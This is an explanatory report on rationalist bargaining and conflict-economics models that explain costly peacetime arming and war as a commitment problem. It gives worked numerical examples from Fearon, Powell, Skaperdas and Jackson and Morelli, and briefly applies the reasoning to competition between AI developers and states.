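# Costly Arming and AI Races as the Peacetime Form of the Commitment Problem

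## Why rivals at peace still spend too much on arms

Arming is spending on the means to coerce, conquer or deter a rival, such as ships, missiles and trained soldiers. It yields no consumption itself, yet states arm even through long stretches of peace. Two rivals that build at the same pace can end up with the balance of power they started with and less to spend on everything else. Economists and political scientists trace this waste to the lack of any court or police force above states that could hold them to their promises, which also accounts for some wars. They call this condition anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder in this literature. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to apply the same reasoning to the competition for the most capable AI systems.

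### Why a deal should beat a war

The usual starting point is a puzzle from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). War destroys lives and property, so both sides would always have done better to reach the same final settlement without fighting. The puzzle is why rational leaders do not reach it beforehand. The winner's expectation of gaining more than the war would cost does not explain this, because the winner would have gained even more from the same terms without a war.

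Fearon's example has two people dividing $100. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each ($50 minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let *p* be the chance that state A defeats state B, and let *c*A and *c*B be their costs of war, as shares of the value of whatever they dispute. A gains from any deal that gives it more than *p* − *c*A, and B gains from any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*B. Fearon calls the space between those two points the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

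The result needs three assumptions: that there is some true probability of victory, that neither leader enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the rivals can divide what they are arguing over. The third looks the weakest, since some things, such as a throne, cannot be shared. But Fearon thought this rarely prevents a bargain, because states can add money or trade one issue against another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia without a war over either.

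If a better deal nearly always exists, something must keep rivals from finding it or keeping it. They may not find it because each has private information about its own strength or resolve, and a reason to bluff. This report is about the other obstacle, the commitment problem, in which a deal that would leave all parties better off fails because at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

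Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face the other in an open gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Suppose, in the $100 example, that whoever attacks first now wins three times in four. A surprise attack is then worth $75 less the $20 cost of fighting, or $55, so each side needs at least $55 to stay peaceful, and there is only $100 to share. An even split would give each side $50, more than the $30 each expects if both attack at once, but it collapses because either side can expect $55 from attacking first. The first attacker's edge is an offensive advantage, meaning anything that raises an attacker's chance of winning at given force levels.

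An expected power shift, meaning a change over time in who would win a war, can do the same damage as surprise. The rising state cannot commit to keeping its demands as low as they are today. Before 1914, Austrian and German leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there to avoid an attack, but Fearon judged such a deal so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Even if the declining side does not fear invasion, it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

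He limited his claims about how much history this explains. He did not find that even the leaders of July 1914, who held extreme views about the value of striking first, reasoned that this advantage made war unavoidable. He thought that offensive advantages and power shifts mostly make war more likely by narrowing the range of workable deals, which leaves less room for error when states also bluff or misjudge.

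### Paying for a peace that no promise secures

This account takes each state's chance of winning as given and leaves out what the state spent on arms to get it. Robert Powell (2006) pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that many models of war share this omission and so contain no guns-versus-butter trade-off. That trade-off exists because a state cannot consume or otherwise invest the resources it spends on arms.

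When arms cost money, rivals' inability to commit can lead to arming instead of war. A state that cannot believe its rival's promises can buy enough force to deter the rival from breaking them, or enough to hold its own in bargaining. The rival has the same reason to buy. The two sides stay at peace, but both have paid for forces that largely cancel each other out.

In *Anarchy*, the economist Stergios Skaperdas (2005) describes two countries that first divide their resources between guns and butter, then negotiate over how to share what is in dispute, and fight only if the talks fail. He gives good reasons to expect the talks to succeed: war destroys part of what is in dispute, and most leaders would rather not risk its uncertain outcome. But each side's guns affect the terms of the settlement, and neither side can commit to a level of arming, so both arm before they negotiate.

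To put a number on the waste, one needs a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' arms into each side's share of a prize or chance of winning a war. Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, survey several. The simplest gives each side a share equal to its share of all the arms:

A's share = *G*A / (*G*A + *G*B)

where *G*A and *G*B are what the two states spend on arms. Say that each state has resources of 1, which the other cannot touch, and that the two split a prize of 0.8 by this rule. A ends up with

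1 − *G*A + 0.8 × *G*A / (*G*A + *G*B)

A goes on arming until one more unit of spending brings in exactly one more unit of prize. Taking B's arms as fixed and differentiating, that point comes where

0.8 × *G*B / (*G*A + *G*B)² = 1

The same condition holds for B with the roles reversed, so both states spend the same amount, *G*. Substituting *G* for both amounts turns the left side into 0.8*G* / 4*G*², which simplifies to 0.2 / *G*, so *G* = 0.2. Each state spends a quarter of the prize and receives half of it, 0.4, the same share it would have received if neither had armed. Together they spend 0.4, which is half the value of the prize.

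Both states would be better off if they disarmed together, but neither can safely disarm first. The table shows some of the possibilities.

| What happens | A's arms | B's arms | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| A arms slightly against an unarmed B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| Both keep to a limit of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| A breaks that limit | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
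| Both arm as the formula predicts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| A cuts its arms alone | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.17 | 1.33 |

Total disarmament is the best joint outcome but also the most fragile, because a state that arms even slightly against an unarmed rival takes the whole prize. The half-way limit is less tempting to break, but a state still gains by breaking it. Spending 0.2 each is the only outcome in which neither state gains by changing its own spending.

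The gap between 1.40 and 1.20 is each state's cost of anarchy, the subject of Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). The cost of anarchy is what rivals lose, compared with the best outcome they could all have, because no third party can enforce their agreements.

The finding that rivals waste resources on arms is more robust than the figure of one half. In the more general formula, each side's arms carry an exponent, *m*, which measures how strongly an advantage in arms affects the outcome. The rivals together waste a share *m*/2 of the prize, which is half of it when *m* is 1 and a quarter when *m* is one half. The loss also grows with what is at stake. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas keep *m* at 1 but let the two sides fight over everything they produce instead of a fixed prize, each side puts half of all its resources into guns. They wrote in 2007 that, to their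 knowledge, nobody had estimated such a formula from data.

How much rivals arm also depends on the rule for dividing the prize. Skaperdas finds that rivals who expect to settle can arm more than rivals who expect to fight. If war would destroy a quarter of the 0.8 prize, leaving 0.6, states that expect war spend 0.15 each. States that expect to divide the undamaged prize in proportion to arms spend 0.2 each, because the prize is larger. They still net more, 0.2 each against 0.15. If the two sides instead split evenly whatever they save by not fighting, arms have less effect on each side's share, and spending falls back to 0.15. Skaperdas concludes that norms against threats can lower arming even where nobody enforces them.

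### What better information and repeated dealings can cure

Rivals can overspend on arms even when neither is uncertain about the other. In the example above, each state knows the other's resources, aims and exact spending, and each still buys 0.2. Fearon makes the same point about war. In his commitment problems, the states understand each other perfectly, and mistrust arises because the situation rewards breaking the deal. Much writing on the "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe, instead attributes arming to each side's uncertainty about what the other wants. That uncertainty can make matters worse, but removing it would not change the incentive to arm. In the second row of the table, inspectors who confirmed that B had disarmed would only show A that it could take the prize.

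Repetition is a more serious remedy. If the two states could choose only between no arms and 0.2, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players who meet repeatedly can escape it by punishing cheating. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of two powers that may refrain from shooting down each other's reconnaissance satellites because each knows the other would retaliate.

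The worked example shows how patient the states must be to stay disarmed. Suppose the prize of 0.8 is available again every year, and both states have agreed to disarm. A state that cheats gains almost 0.4 in that year. Its rival then rearms, and the cheat gets 1.2 instead of 1.4 in every later year, a loss of 0.2 a year. Keeping the agreement is better for a state as long as it values each year at least two-thirds as highly as the one before. Fearon adds that rivals who expect to live with an agreement for a long time also have more reason to hold out for better terms, so the patience that makes a deal easy to enforce can make it slow to reach. He thought this fitted the early Cold War arms competition better than the standard theory did.

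Punishment can deter cheating only if the victim survives to deliver it. Suppose that A can also eliminate B for good in the year it cheats. A then collects 1.8 in every later year, against the 1.4 it would get by keeping the agreement, so it does better by cheating however patient it is. Repeated dealings can therefore reduce the arms that rivals buy for bargaining strength, but they cannot reduce arming below the level that guards against an attack that eliminates one side. That level is the war constraint, the least arming at which neither side gains by arming suddenly and attacking.

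Such a floor can be expensive to maintain year after year. Powell observed that states may prefer to fight when the long-run cost of deterring an attack exceeds the expected cost of trying to remove the threat. Armed peace and war are thus both costly responses to the lack of a credible guarantee against attack, and a rivalry can move from the first to the second.

### The question for AI

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states value being ahead in AI capability, beyond the direct use of the systems. The costs that resemble arming are the money spent on computing power for the sake of the lead and the safety work that competitors skip to keep up. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would carry the same costs as other arms races, because military systems might draw resources away from safer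 civilian uses such as medical research.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals with the other outcome, war. It examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too great for others to resist. If rivals were sure that the United States would gain such a lead and abuse it, they would be hard to reassure and might start a preventive war. The paper treats it as more realistic that rivals would be quite uncertain on both counts, so that even partial reassurance might keep them from attacking.

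Do AI races more closely resemble two states that each spend 0.2 to keep the half they already had, or a dispute in which one side decides waiting is too risky?

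## Theory: how much arming it takes to keep the peace

In the one-shot contest described above, two states each spent 0.2 on arms to win a better share of a prize, and neither could use those arms to destroy the other. Real rivals can attack as well as bargain. Whether they keep an expensive peace or go to war depends on how much each must spend to deter the other from attacking, and on whether peace is still worth that much spending.

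### Powell's model: deterrence as a running cost

Economic models of conflict long left out the decision to fight. Jackson and Morelli note in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2007) that most earlier work either assumed a contest would happen or replaced it with a formula for the settlement, so excessive arming was the only possible waste. They name one important exception, Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993).

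In Powell's model, two states interact over infinitely many periods. In each period, they divide limited resources between consumption, which they value for its own sake, and military power, and they decide whether to attack. They take turns setting their arms, so each can respond while the other's forces are fixed. A state that spends too little on arms is therefore vulnerable to a rival that can see its weakness and exploit it, while a state that spends more than deterrence requires gives up consumption for nothing.

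Powell worked out conditions under which neither state ever attacks. He found that one such peace leaves both states better off than any other peaceful outcome of the game. The states can reach it with Markov strategies, which depend only on the present situation. Both states keep paying for arms in every period of this outcome, which Jackson and Morelli describe as a stalemate and perpetual peace.

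Powell also concluded that anarchy has little significance specific to international politics. If he was right, the argument should also apply to rivals other than states, if they can seriously harm each other and cannot commit not to.

### Fearon's model, step by step

In Powell's model, states arm only to attack or to deter. Fearon's 2018 model adds a set of disputed issues that the two sides settle in peacetime, and their arms influence the terms. Each period runs as follows.

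1. Each state has resources worth 1. Both choose at the same time how much to spend on arms, *a*, and consume the rest.
2. Each state sees the other's arms and decides whether to attack.
3. If neither attacks, they settle the disputed issues, which are worth *g* in every period. Equally armed states get half each.
4. If either attacks, they fight a war that eliminates the loser for good. From then on the winner has the whole of *g*, its own resources of 1 and the loser's territory, worth *u* to it in every period. It has no further need of arms. The war costs it *c*, which Fearon spreads over all later periods so that the cost still matters to states that care mainly about the long run.

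Two states that each spend *a* and stay at peace therefore get 1 − *a* + *g*/2 per period. A winner gets *g* − *c* + 1 + *u*, and a loser gets nothing.

If arms served only to win a larger share of *g*, patient states could agree to have none, because a state that cheated would cause its rival to rearm. The option of conquest removes this deterrent, as the earlier arithmetic showed, because a state that eliminates its rival faces no retaliation.

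A breakout is a rapid build-up meant to win before the rival can respond. It is possible in Fearon's model because states arm simultaneously, so the victim learns of the build-up only after it has fixed its own forces for the period.

Agreed arms levels must therefore be high enough to make a breakout unattractive, which is the war constraint. It takes a simple form for states that value the future almost as highly as the present. A single year's consumption counts for very little to such a state, so if it breaks out at all it may as well put everything it has into arms. Peace holds if

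1 − *a* + *g*/2 ≥ *p*(1, *a*) × (*g* − *c* + 1 + *u*)

where *p*(1, *a*) is the chance that an attacker who has spent 1 on arms defeats a defender who has spent *a*. The left side is what a state gets from peace in each period. The right side is what a winner gets, multiplied by the chance of winning.

For that chance, take

*p*(1, *a*) = *m* / (*m* + *a*)

Here *m* measures offensive advantage, unlike the exponent *m* in the contest formula above. With equal forces, an attacker and a defender have equal chances of winning when *m* is 1, and the defender has the better chance when *m* is below 1.

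### What peace costs in a worked example

Let the issues be worth 0.8 again, the rival's territory 0.5 and the cost of war 0.3. Peace is then worth 1.4 − *a* to each state, and victory is worth 0.8 − 0.3 + 1 + 0.5, or 2.0. If neither state has arms, a breakout is certain to succeed and yields 2.0, compared with 1.4 from peace, so unarmed peace fails.

If *m* is 0.3 and both states spend 0.1, a breakout succeeds 75% of the time and is worth 1.5, while peace is worth 1.3. If both spend 0.2, a breakout succeeds 60% of the time and is worth 1.2, the same as peace. So 0.2 is the lowest level of spending that keeps the peace. The table gives the same calculation for other values of *m*.

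| Offensive advantage, *m* | Attacker's chance with equal forces | Least arms that keep the peace | Chance that a breakout succeeds | Value of peace to each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.05 | 68% | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.11 | 64% | 1.29 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.20 | 60% | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 29% | 0.40 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Above 0.41 | Over 29% | None | | |

The fourth column shows that, perhaps surprisingly, a breakout becomes less likely to succeed as attacking gets easier. The reason, which Fearon describes, is that arming to deter an attack lowers the value of peace. A state in this example will leave its rival alone as long as its chance of a successful breakout is no more than (1.4 − *a*)/2. If arms cost nothing, peace would be worth 1.4 whatever the value of *m*, and a 70% chance of success would not lead to an attack in any row. But when *m* rises, both states have to spend more on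 arms, so peace is worth less to them and they are willing to attack with a lower chance of success. Each state must therefore arm enough to reduce its rival's chance further.

At *m* = 0.3, a state would need arms of 0.13 to deter its rival if arming did not reduce the value of peace. But once both states spend 0.13, the value of peace falls from 1.40 to 1.27, and deterrence takes 0.17. Spending 0.17 lowers the value of peace again, which raises the requirement to 0.19, and so on until it settles at 0.20. About a third of that final amount only offsets the value of peace lost through arming. Above *m* = 0.41, the requirement never settles and no level of arms keeps the peace, because each increase in arms reduces the value of peace by more than the extra deterrence can make up for.

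The last column also shows that peace can be costly and fragile even when an attack between equal forces would probably fail. In the row where a breakout has a 50% chance of success, defenders still win about 71% of battles between equal forces. Yet each state spends 40% of its resources on arms, and a small improvement in the attacker's prospects would leave no stable level of arms. The defender's advantage is not enough when the attacker can put all its resources into the war and the defender has set aside only part of its own.

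Besides offensive advantage, the arms required to keep the peace depend on the cost of war and on how much each state values the other's territory. Starting again from *m* = 0.3 and arms of 0.20, the requirement falls to 0.12 if the cost of war rises from 0.3 to 0.5. It falls instead to 0.03 if neither state places any value on the other's territory. Raising the value of the disputed issues from 0.8 to 1.0 barely changes it, because peace gives each state half of the increase. If the cost of war is at least *u* + *g*/2, which is 0.9 in this example, neither state would attack even an unarmed rival, so the requirement is zero. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) also treat unarmed peace as possible, in a one-period guns-versus-butter model with complete information where peace preserves the status quo.

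Fearon mainly studied the conditions for peace and how attractive it is. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extended his model to cover what happens when peace fails. They confirm that while peace lasts, every increase in offensive advantage leaves states worse off, because they have to spend more on deterrence. Once offensive advantage is large enough to cause war, further increases leave states better off. When the attacker has a large edge, being the attacker matters more than having a somewhat bigger army, so states spend less on arms, and wars tend to end sooner. States do best when defence is very strong and worst when offensive advantage is intermediate, because deterrence is then expensive and any war that occurs is long.

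That result depends on leaders judging the balance correctly. Bressler and colleagues warn that governments have often overestimated the attacker's chances. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 were meant to be quick but turned into years of attrition. Their model also assumes that the costs of anarchy end when one state is eliminated, which largely leaves out how the losing population fares under the winner.

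### How much of the cost an agreement can remove

The worked example splits the cost of anarchy into two parts. If the states do not cooperate and instead divide the issues in proportion to their arms, as in the earlier contest, each spends 0.2 to compete for the 0.8. This assumes that 0.2 is also enough to deter a breakout. An agreement to stop competing over the issues can recover some of this money, but, as Fearon found, only as far as the war constraint allows.

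At *m* = 0.1, the constraint is 0.05, so an agreement can save each state 0.15 of the 0.20 it would otherwise spend. At *m* = 0.2, the saving is 0.09. At *m* = 0.3, there is no saving, because the states need the whole 0.20 for deterrence even if they stop using arms as bargaining leverage.

Agreements that stop at the constraint are easier to sustain than total disarmament because the small remaining arsenals make cheating less profitable. At *m* = 0.1, a state that breaks a limit of 0.05 to gain leverage over the issues gains about 0.10 in that year but loses about 0.15 in every later year, once its rival has rearmed. Keeping to the limit is worthwhile even for a state that values each year at only 41% of the one before, whereas total disarmament in the earlier example required states to value each year at two-thirds of the one before.

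An arms limit can also be too low. If states at *m* = 0.3 agreed to spend 0.1 each, they would save money while the agreement lasted, but each would have a reason to break out. Negotiators who measured success by the size of the cuts could therefore make war more likely. To avoid this, they would need some idea of *m*, which states have to guess from past wars and from weapons not yet used in battle.

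Patience and norms about how to settle disputes can therefore reduce only the arms that add bargaining strength. The amount of arms needed to prevent conquest will change only with what an attacker would gain from conquest, what it would lose in attempting it, or how likely it is to succeed.

### When the rivals are unequal

So far the two states have been identical. When they want different things, the state that wants less can end up spending more. Suppose that *m* = 0.2, state A values its rival's territory at 0.5, and state B has no interest in territory. If they still split the issues evenly, A has to spend about 0.03 to deter B, while B has to spend about 0.09, three times as much, to deter A because A wants B's territory.

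Fearon finds the same tendency when both states also compete over issues. If one state comes to value territory more, the other tends to arm more. He notes a parallel with the political scientist David Lake, who used a different mechanism to argue that democracies can be "powerful pacifists" with strong armies but little interest in conquest. The size of a state's forces is therefore weak evidence about what it wants. An observer who assumed that the state with the higher military spending was the aggressor would choose wrongly between A and B.

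Arming can also take a larger share of a smaller state's resources. Suppose that A has twice B's resources, that each values the other's territory at half of the other's yearly resources, and that *m* is 0.1. The issues are still worth 0.8 and the cost of war is still 0.3. A then needs arms of about 0.09, or 4% of its resources. B needs only about 0.06, but that is 6% of its resources. B's share is larger because A can put twice as much into a breakout, and B has to meet that threat from a smaller budget.

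The two requirements also depend on each other. A's spending makes peace worth less to A, so B needs slightly more arms to deter it, and vice versa. Both states therefore pay for one state's ambitions. Fearon calls this a security externality, a harm that one state's efforts to protect itself impose on its rival even if the first state has no plan to attack.

### Whether a steady level of arms can last

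The war constraint gives the lowest level of arming at which neither state gains by building up and attacking. But a state might also want to spend a little less than the agreed level. Jackson and Morelli argue that this temptation is enough to make a lasting peace break down.

In the model, two countries choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choices, and then decide whether to go to war. The winner takes a share of the loser's future resources. There are no disputed issues, so the countries arm only for war or deterrence. Both use Markov strategies, so they do not punish each other for what happened in earlier periods.

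The worked example shows the difficulty when the disputed issues are removed. With *g* at zero, *m* at 0.2 and the other values unchanged, the war constraint is 0.054. If one state expects its rival to spend that amount, it can cut its own arms almost to nothing, to 0.003. The rival sees the cut, but with only 0.054 to attack with, it would win less than 79% of the time, which is not enough to make war worthwhile. The first state therefore saves on arms without being attacked. But the rival can anticipate the cut, and a state that expects an almost unarmed opponent does best to build up fully and attack, so neither a high nor a low level of arms is stable.

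The states in Powell's model avoid this trap because they take turns, so a state that cuts its arms cannot restore them before its rival moves. Jackson and Morelli conclude that if any aspect of a country's forces is not fixed when the other responds, war will happen sooner or later. They find cases of perpetual peace at a steady, positive level of arms, but only when both sides value war and peace exactly equally. A slight change in the cost of war, or in how much the countries value the future, breaks that equality.

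The outcome depends on the cost of war. One example assumes that a country values next year half as much as this year, that the victor captures half of the loser's future resources, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms. If war costs more than half a year's resources, neither country needs to arm, and peace can last forever. If it costs less than an eighth of a year's resources, the countries can end up each spending 37.5% of their resources on arms and then fighting at once, because a war is cheaper than paying for forces that large year after year. Between these two levels, war has some chance of breaking out in every period, though peace may last a very long time first.

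In this middle range, countries have to vary their arms unpredictably. Jackson and Morelli show that three types of arms level must all appear. "Doves" are sometimes attacked and never attack, "hawks" sometimes attack and are never attacked, and "deterrents" do badly against weak opponents but are strong enough to keep hawks from attacking. Deterrents are needed because, with only hawks and doves, a country that gained from being a hawk against doves would gain even more from being one against other hawks, since it would also avoid a war. Every country would then choose to be a hawk. Deterrents reduce the gains from being a hawk, so being a dove can also be worthwhile.

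Few defence ministries choose their budgets at random, and Jackson and Morelli offer two interpretations of the randomized arms levels in their model. A country's choice may depend on internal decisions that outsiders cannot see, so that it only looks random to a rival. Or the different levels may be spread across many countries, each of which keeps to one level without knowing which opponent it will face.

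In a simplified version of their model with three arms levels, war becomes less frequent when a hawk is more likely to beat a dove, because more countries choose deterrent levels. This is counterintuitive, like the breakout chances in the worked example. The countries may not be better off, since they may also spend more on arms.

Jackson and Morelli also examined a partial solution to the commitment problem, in which countries have some chance each period of signing a binding agreement where a dove pays a hawk not to attack. Up to a point, a higher chance of agreement makes war less frequent overall. But more countries become hawks and fewer become deterrents, so war is more likely in any period when no agreement is available. Total welfare does not change, because countries adjust their arms to exploit the new opportunity, or to guard against it, until they have used up the gain from fighting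 less.

Fearon's answer to the unravelling argument is that arms also give a state bargaining leverage. When the disputed issues are restored to the model and states don't cooperate, each spends 0.2 on arms to secure its share of the issues. A state that cuts its arms below 0.2 loses more on the issues than it saves. Deterrence requires no more than 0.2 up to *m* = 0.3, so in that range states have their own reason to stay at a level that also keeps the peace. If they have agreed to a lower level, such as 0.05 at *m* = 0.1, each is tempted to arm more, but the threat that its rival will rearm can deter it.

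The answer is weaker when deterrence is expensive. At *m* = 0.4, keeping the peace takes 0.4 from each state. At that level, the last unit of spending gains only half a unit's worth of issues, and a state that cuts back slightly is in no danger from a rival with similar forces. Jackson and Morelli's argument then applies again, unless states can deter each other from cutting by threatening a later response. The Markov strategies in their model rule out such threats. The case for a steady armed peace is therefore strongest when the disputed issues are valuable and conquest is hard.

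### When rivals do not know each other's aims

The states in all these models know what their rivals want, but an older tradition explains arming by uncertainty about rivals' aims. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states that want only to keep what they have can still frighten each other, because the forces that protect one may also threaten its neighbour. The danger is smallest when defence has the advantage and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd later developed this idea using rational choice theory. In their work, a state estimates how likely its rival is to be an aggressor and revises that estimate when the rival arms or holds back. Restraint can reassure a rival if it involves a sacrifice or risk that an aggressor would not accept.

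In Fearon's account, by contrast, the cost arises even when both sides know everything about each other, because arming affects the value of peace and the value of peace affects how much they arm.

The worked example shows how much arming each explanation can account for. Take *m* = 0.2 again and suppose that neither state values the other's territory. If both know this, each needs arms of only about 0.02. They still need some because the winner of a war would get all the disputed issues, a gain of 0.4 for a war that costs 0.3. If each state fears that the other might value its territory at 0.5 and arms for that worst case, each will spend 0.11. Uncertainty then accounts for more than four-fifths of the spending on deterrence, and convincing reassurance could eliminate that share. But if the two states do value each other's territory at 0.5, each must spend 0.11 even when there is no uncertainty.

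How far reassurance can reduce arming depends largely on whether rivals are satisfied with what they have, which the models do not determine. A state might also accept some risk of attack instead of arming against the worst case. Uncertainty would then add less to its spending and more to the chance of war.

The two accounts lead to different advice about unilateral cuts. Suppose that both states spend 0.11 and one cuts its forces to 0.05 to show that it means no harm. A breakout against it would then succeed 80% of the time. A rival with no interest in territory would value a breakout at 1.2, less than the 1.29 it gets from peace, and would not attack. A rival that values the territory at 0.5 would value a breakout at 1.6 and attack. In Kydd's account, taking such a risk can make a gesture convincing, but in Fearon's, a cut below the war constraint tempts even a rival whose aims are fully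 known.

They also differ over what should reduce military spending. If uncertainty drives arming, spending should fall as rivals learn more about each other's intentions. If the war constraint drives it, such learning should make little difference on its own, and spending should fall when conquest becomes less profitable, more costly or harder to carry out.

In Powell's model, Jackson and Morelli's model and the worked example, states buy their forces afresh in each period. In practice, tanks and missiles last for decades, so a rival cannot assume they will be gone next year. Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) studies the case in which arms accumulate from one period to the next.

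## Theory: when weapons accumulate and when rivals fight instead

In Fearon's 2011 draft, weapons last forever once built. The simplest version of the model has two identical states and no cost of keeping weapons.

1. Each state receives the same resources and chooses whether to spend part of them on one more unit of arms. Both choose at the same time.
2. Each state sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack.
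3. An attacker wins if it has at least *k* times as many arms as the defender. From then on it keeps its own resources and gains something from the loser's territory in every period, while the loser gets nothing. An attacker with fewer arms than that loses everything.

The force ratio *k* is the number of units an attacker needs for each unit the defender has. A high *k* therefore favours the defender, whereas a high *m* in the 2018 model favours the attacker.

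### Building until a breakout would fail

Suppose that both states have *a* units of arms, and one of them builds another while its rival does not. Its attack with *a* + 1 units succeeds if *a* + 1 is at least *k* times *a*, so this breakout fails once *a* exceeds 1/(*k* − 1). The states therefore build in every period until their stocks reach the smallest whole number above 1/(*k* − 1), and then they stop.

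The table gives this stable stock for several force ratios. The last column gives the average value of peace to each state per period, where 1 is the value of never arming. It assumes that a unit of arms costs half of one period's resources and that a state values each period nine-tenths as highly as the one before (a discount factor of 0.9).

| Force ratio an attacker needs, *k* | Stable stock for each state | Ratio a breakout would achieve | Average value of peace |
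|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| 1 | None; both build for ever | | 0.50 |

A unit here is whatever a state can build before its rival notices and responds. It could be one battleship or a hundred missiles. Better monitoring, such as by inspectors or satellites, makes the unit smaller, so the states can stop building sooner. The size of the arsenals depends on this monitoring as well as on the weapons.

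States in this model do not arm if conquest is worth too little. With the costs used in the table, a build-up starts only if a victor would gain more than about 6% of a period's resources from the loser's territory in every later period.

Neither state tries to get ahead, even though a large enough lead wins the war, because the weaker state would probably build enough to prevent such a lead. Suppose that *k* = 1.5 and one state has five units against the other's four. A sixth unit would let the leader win, but only if the weaker state does not build as well. If the weaker state were sure to build, the leader would be wasting its money by building. If the leader were sure not to build, the weaker state would not need to build either, and then the leader should build. Each state must therefore choose at random whether to build. If conquest is worth 0.8 per period and the costs are as before,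 the weaker state builds about 93% of the time and the leader less than 1% of the time. The chance of war in any period is about 1 in 2,500, and the stocks usually return to equality.

A lead of five to three is different because the leader can attack successfully unless the weaker state catches up at once. If both build, the leader's six units to four are still enough to win. When building is cheap or the states are patient, the leader almost certainly builds and the weaker state probably gives up. Small gaps between large arsenals tend to close, while larger gaps tend to end in conquest or coercion. A gap of one unit is more dangerous early in a race, since two units against one is already a winning ratio at *k* = 1.5.

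### When the race is too expensive to run

In a more general version of the model, having more arms makes victory more likely but not certain. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms, conquest is worth 0.8 per period, and the other numbers are unchanged. A breakout is then unprofitable if the attacker's chance of winning is at most 59%. When each state has two units, a breakout gives the attacker three of the five units, or a 60% chance. When each has three, it gives the attacker four of seven, or 57%, so the states stop arming at three units each.

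The states could instead build once and then fight, each with an even chance of taking everything. They choose peace because fighting is worth an average of 0.860 per period, slightly less than the 0.865 from building up to three units.

Suppose instead that a state's chance of winning depends on the square of its arms, so that the same advantage in numbers counts for more. The stable stock doubles to six. Building up to it is worth 0.77, while fighting is still worth 0.86, so the states go to war in the first period. If they had started with four or five units each, the remaining build-up would have cost little enough for them to finish it and stay at peace.

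Fearon concludes that, between equal rivals, a build-up does not itself create danger, and that not building would be dangerous. But expecting an expensive race can lead states to fight before it starts. Even if this expense does not lead directly to war, he argues, it should make states more willing to risk war in a crisis over something else. He thought Realists, who explain international politics by the distribution of power, had almost entirely missed this pressure.

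A larger advantage for the attacker, a higher value placed on territory and a lower cost of war all make immediate war more likely. The effect of cheaper weapons is unclear, because each unit costs less but the states need more units. Patience also has opposing effects. Patient states care more about the peace at the end of the race, but they also have to build more to reach it.

### What arms limits can do in this model

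In the 2018 model, an agreement could save money because states also use arms as leverage over disputed issues. In the 2011 draft, states arm only to attack or deter, so they never buy more arms than they need to prevent war, and no agreement can hold them below that level.

Agreements can still help by improving monitoring, which lowers the stock that each state needs. They can also let the states cut their stocks together if the requirement later falls and weapons are costly to keep. Suppose both states have four units when a change in technology makes three enough. Neither can safely cut alone, because having three units against four would invite an attack, but both would be better off if they cut at the same time.

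The cost of keeping weapons can also undermine the peace, because upkeep makes an armed peace less attractive and a victor no longer has to pay it. In the example where the stable stock is three, Fearon's condition implies that the stock rises to four if each unit costs 1% of a period's resources to maintain. At 2%, no stock deters an attack. Adding units up to a stock of four helps, but not enough, and beyond four the extra upkeep weakens the peace more than the extra arms strengthen it by deterring a breakout.

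### Unequal rivals and uncertain aims

When rivals are unequal, the arms race can itself lead to war. Fearon considers a "greedy" state that would gain from conquest and a "status quo" state that would not. The status quo state needs arms only for deterrence. The greedy state would have no use for an army if it were certain the status quo state would build one, and the status quo state would not need an army if it were certain the greedy state would not build one. Each therefore has to guess what the other will do.

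In five numerical examples, the overall chance of war was only between 0.2% and 1.5%. By far the most common result was that the status quo state built one unit and the greedy state built none. But in the riskiest example, if both states had built once, the chance of war from then on was 46%. The only difference between that example and a safer one was that the greedy state valued conquest less. The status quo state took more chances in response, and the risk of war more than doubled.

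In another section of the draft, which Fearon calls more preliminary, one state can build faster than the other. If both build in every period, the ratio between their arsenals never changes, so the slower state cannot catch up. Suppose again that conquest is worth 0.8 and that a state's chance of winning equals its share of arms. A state that builds more than 1.25 times as fast as its rival will then build once and attack. With a smaller advantage, both states build at first and start to gamble on each other's choices only later, so the danger of war comes late in the race. The faster state usually ends up with the larger arsenal.

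Uncertainty about a rival's aims need not cause the spiral of hostility that many writers on the security dilemma expect. Suppose that each state has one unit of arms, that two units each would keep the peace even between greedy states, and that neither knows whether the other is greedy. With the costs used above, a status quo state builds if it thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that its rival is greedy. Both states then build whatever their aims, so peace holds and neither learns whether the other is greedy. Status quo states may still pay for weapons that turn out to be unnecessary. Better monitoring makes them more likely to build, because each round of building is smaller and cheaper.

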